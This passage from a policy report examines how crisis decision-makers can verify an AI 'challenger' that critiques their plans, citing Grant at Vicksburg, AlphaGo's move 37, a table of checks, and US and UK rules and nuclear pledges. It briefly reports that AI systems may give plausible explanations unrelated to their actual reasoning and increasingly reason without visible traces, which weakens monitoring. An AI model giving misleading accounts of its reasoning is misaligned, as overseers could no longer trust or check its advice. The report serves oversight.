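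Predictions about people are the hardest to check. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* points out that predictions based on physical laws can draw on accurate models and directly observed data, which predictions about human interactions lack. Officials therefore have to take a forecast about the mainland's captains largely on trust, and the system's past calibration is one of the few things that could justify it.

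Many options depend on predictions too. Rationing, for instance, works only if the island's people put up with it.

Checking also does nothing about an objection the AI never raised, and a group can spend hours of it on false alarms.

*Large Language Models and Defense Strategy* (Hou and Lax, 2026) reviews research on the risks of using models in national security and recommends "human-AI intermediaries" and rigorous checks on outputs. In a crisis group, the intermediaries could be a small staff who run the AI and verify its facts before leaders read the memo. This would save the leaders time, but the staff could also keep an objection from reaching the president, as Rusk did in 1961.

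How much evidence leaders need should depend on how they use the system. They need little if it only lists options. If they intend to act on the AI's probabilities or be reassured when it raises no objections, they need nearly as much evidence as they would for a system that makes decisions itself, because their own checking protects them very little in those cases.

### When the best advice is hard to understand

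In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) consider the opposite problem, in which an AI gives good advice and its users can't see why it is good. They begin with General Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he cut his army loose from its supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory. General William Sherman, a capable commander, thought the plan reckless, but it led to the city's capture.

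Hill and Blair's modern example is move 37 in the Go match between the AI AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. Hill and Blair conclude that as AI strategies become more creative and harder to follow, commanders must either act on advice they don't understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such advice.

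In the Israeli targeting study, explanations made people more thoughtful about AI advice, but Hill and Blair doubt that explanations can solve this problem. An AI may give a plausible, comforting account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes reading a model's reasoning a weaker check.

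Hill and Blair propose relying on agreement between independently developed AIs. They compare this to artillery, where a mission goes ahead only when separate calculations of the firing data match. Advice would reach the commander if several AIs arrived at it independently, and disagreement would require human scrutiny.

Comparing the plans of several AIs would catch some errors, but it would also tend to filter out the most original ideas. If one AI in five proposed Grant's march and the other four wanted to protect the supply lines, the comparison would reject the march. A human would then have to examine the disagreement and would be in Sherman's position. Artillery calculations also have a correct answer that separate teams can reach, but several AIs may agree on a crisis plan because they learned from the same texts.

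The examples of Grant and Go make the case for original advice look stronger than it is. People remember Grant's gamble partly because it succeeded. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI can test unusual ideas by playing against itself, but it cannot replay a real blockade to see what works.

The dilemma matters less when an AI only objects to a plan, but a challenger also proposes options. Officials can break an unusual option into steps and check each one. If they still can't see why it would work, they should normally reject it. They will sometimes reject a plan that would have worked, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, acting on a plan that nobody understands is the greater risk.

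### Checks before a crisis and within an hour

Shanahan warns that leaders in a crisis may not have time to ask what part AI played in the intelligence behind a nuclear recommendation. Most verification therefore has to happen before a crisis, but a group with an hour to spare can still make some useful checks during one.

| Requirement | Before a crisis | Within an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable sources | Sample old memos and count unsupported claims | Open the sources behind the most serious objections |
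| Stable advice | Repeat and reword hundreds of questions | Run the real question 29 times and sort the objections |
| Calibration | Score forecasts on events that have finished | Ask whether any of those events resembled this crisis |
| Independence | Compare files from two staffs and measure shared errors | Have someone outside the planning team ask the questions |
| Protection from tampering | Let a red team attack the system | Compare hashes and confirm surprising documents with their authors |
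| Records | Reconstruct an exercise from its log | Confirm that the log is running |
| Rehearsal | Run exercises with planted flaws and false objections | Too late |

Checks made within the hour can expose a false claim or an unstable answer, but they can't establish how often the system misses fatal flaws or how the group behaves when the AI is wrong. If a government hasn't studied those questions beforehand, its leaders should use the AI only to suggest options and do calculations that someone can repeat.

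### Official rules and nuclear pledges

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom seems to have a public rule specifically for an AI that criticises a crisis group's plans. In January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. Under the accompanying memo, as quoted by Hindustan Times, three million civilian and military personnel would get AI models "at all classification levels". Intelligence experts told CNN that safety standards and AI tools vary across the US government, and that the country has no single standard for verifying the tools' output. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources knew of similar errors before the ship incident and knew of no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

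Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets general standards for US intelligence analysis that bear on the use of an AI challenger. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainties and separate evidence from judgement. An analyst who passes on a chatbot's conclusion without checking it would have trouble meeting those standards.

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, but it probably would not cover a challenger run by the Cabinet Office. The ministry's concepts centre also has a handbook on influence wargaming. According to *Thumb on the scale*, the handbook calls for statements of confidence in the judges' rulings, the reasons behind them, and red-teaming of the judging itself. The handbook does not govern advice to the cabinet, but these would be sensible requirements for any simulation an AI challenger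 uses.

Pledges about nuclear weapons are more explicit about human control, but they leave plenty of room for AI advice. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that have promised in varying words that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a nonbinding agreement that, as Shanahan describes it, AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. That agreement does not rule out using AI to draft a list of options, because drafting options neither authorises nor executes a launch.

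A 2022 working paper by the United States, Britain and France comes closest to covering advice. The three states promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. Advice to a president surely helps inform such a decision. But the paper doesn't mention AI, and officials who read and checked the AI's memo would meet the requirement that people stay involved. Shanahan notes that the US State Department put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

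American commanders also expect AI to play some part. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority.

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment used to develop nuclear options. Without such a rule, a president could keep every pledge and still not know that a model had drafted one of the options. Disclosure would be simple for an AI challenger, because the group asks for its memo, but harder for intelligence reports from lower levels, where an analyst may have used a chatbot and formatted the result like any other report.
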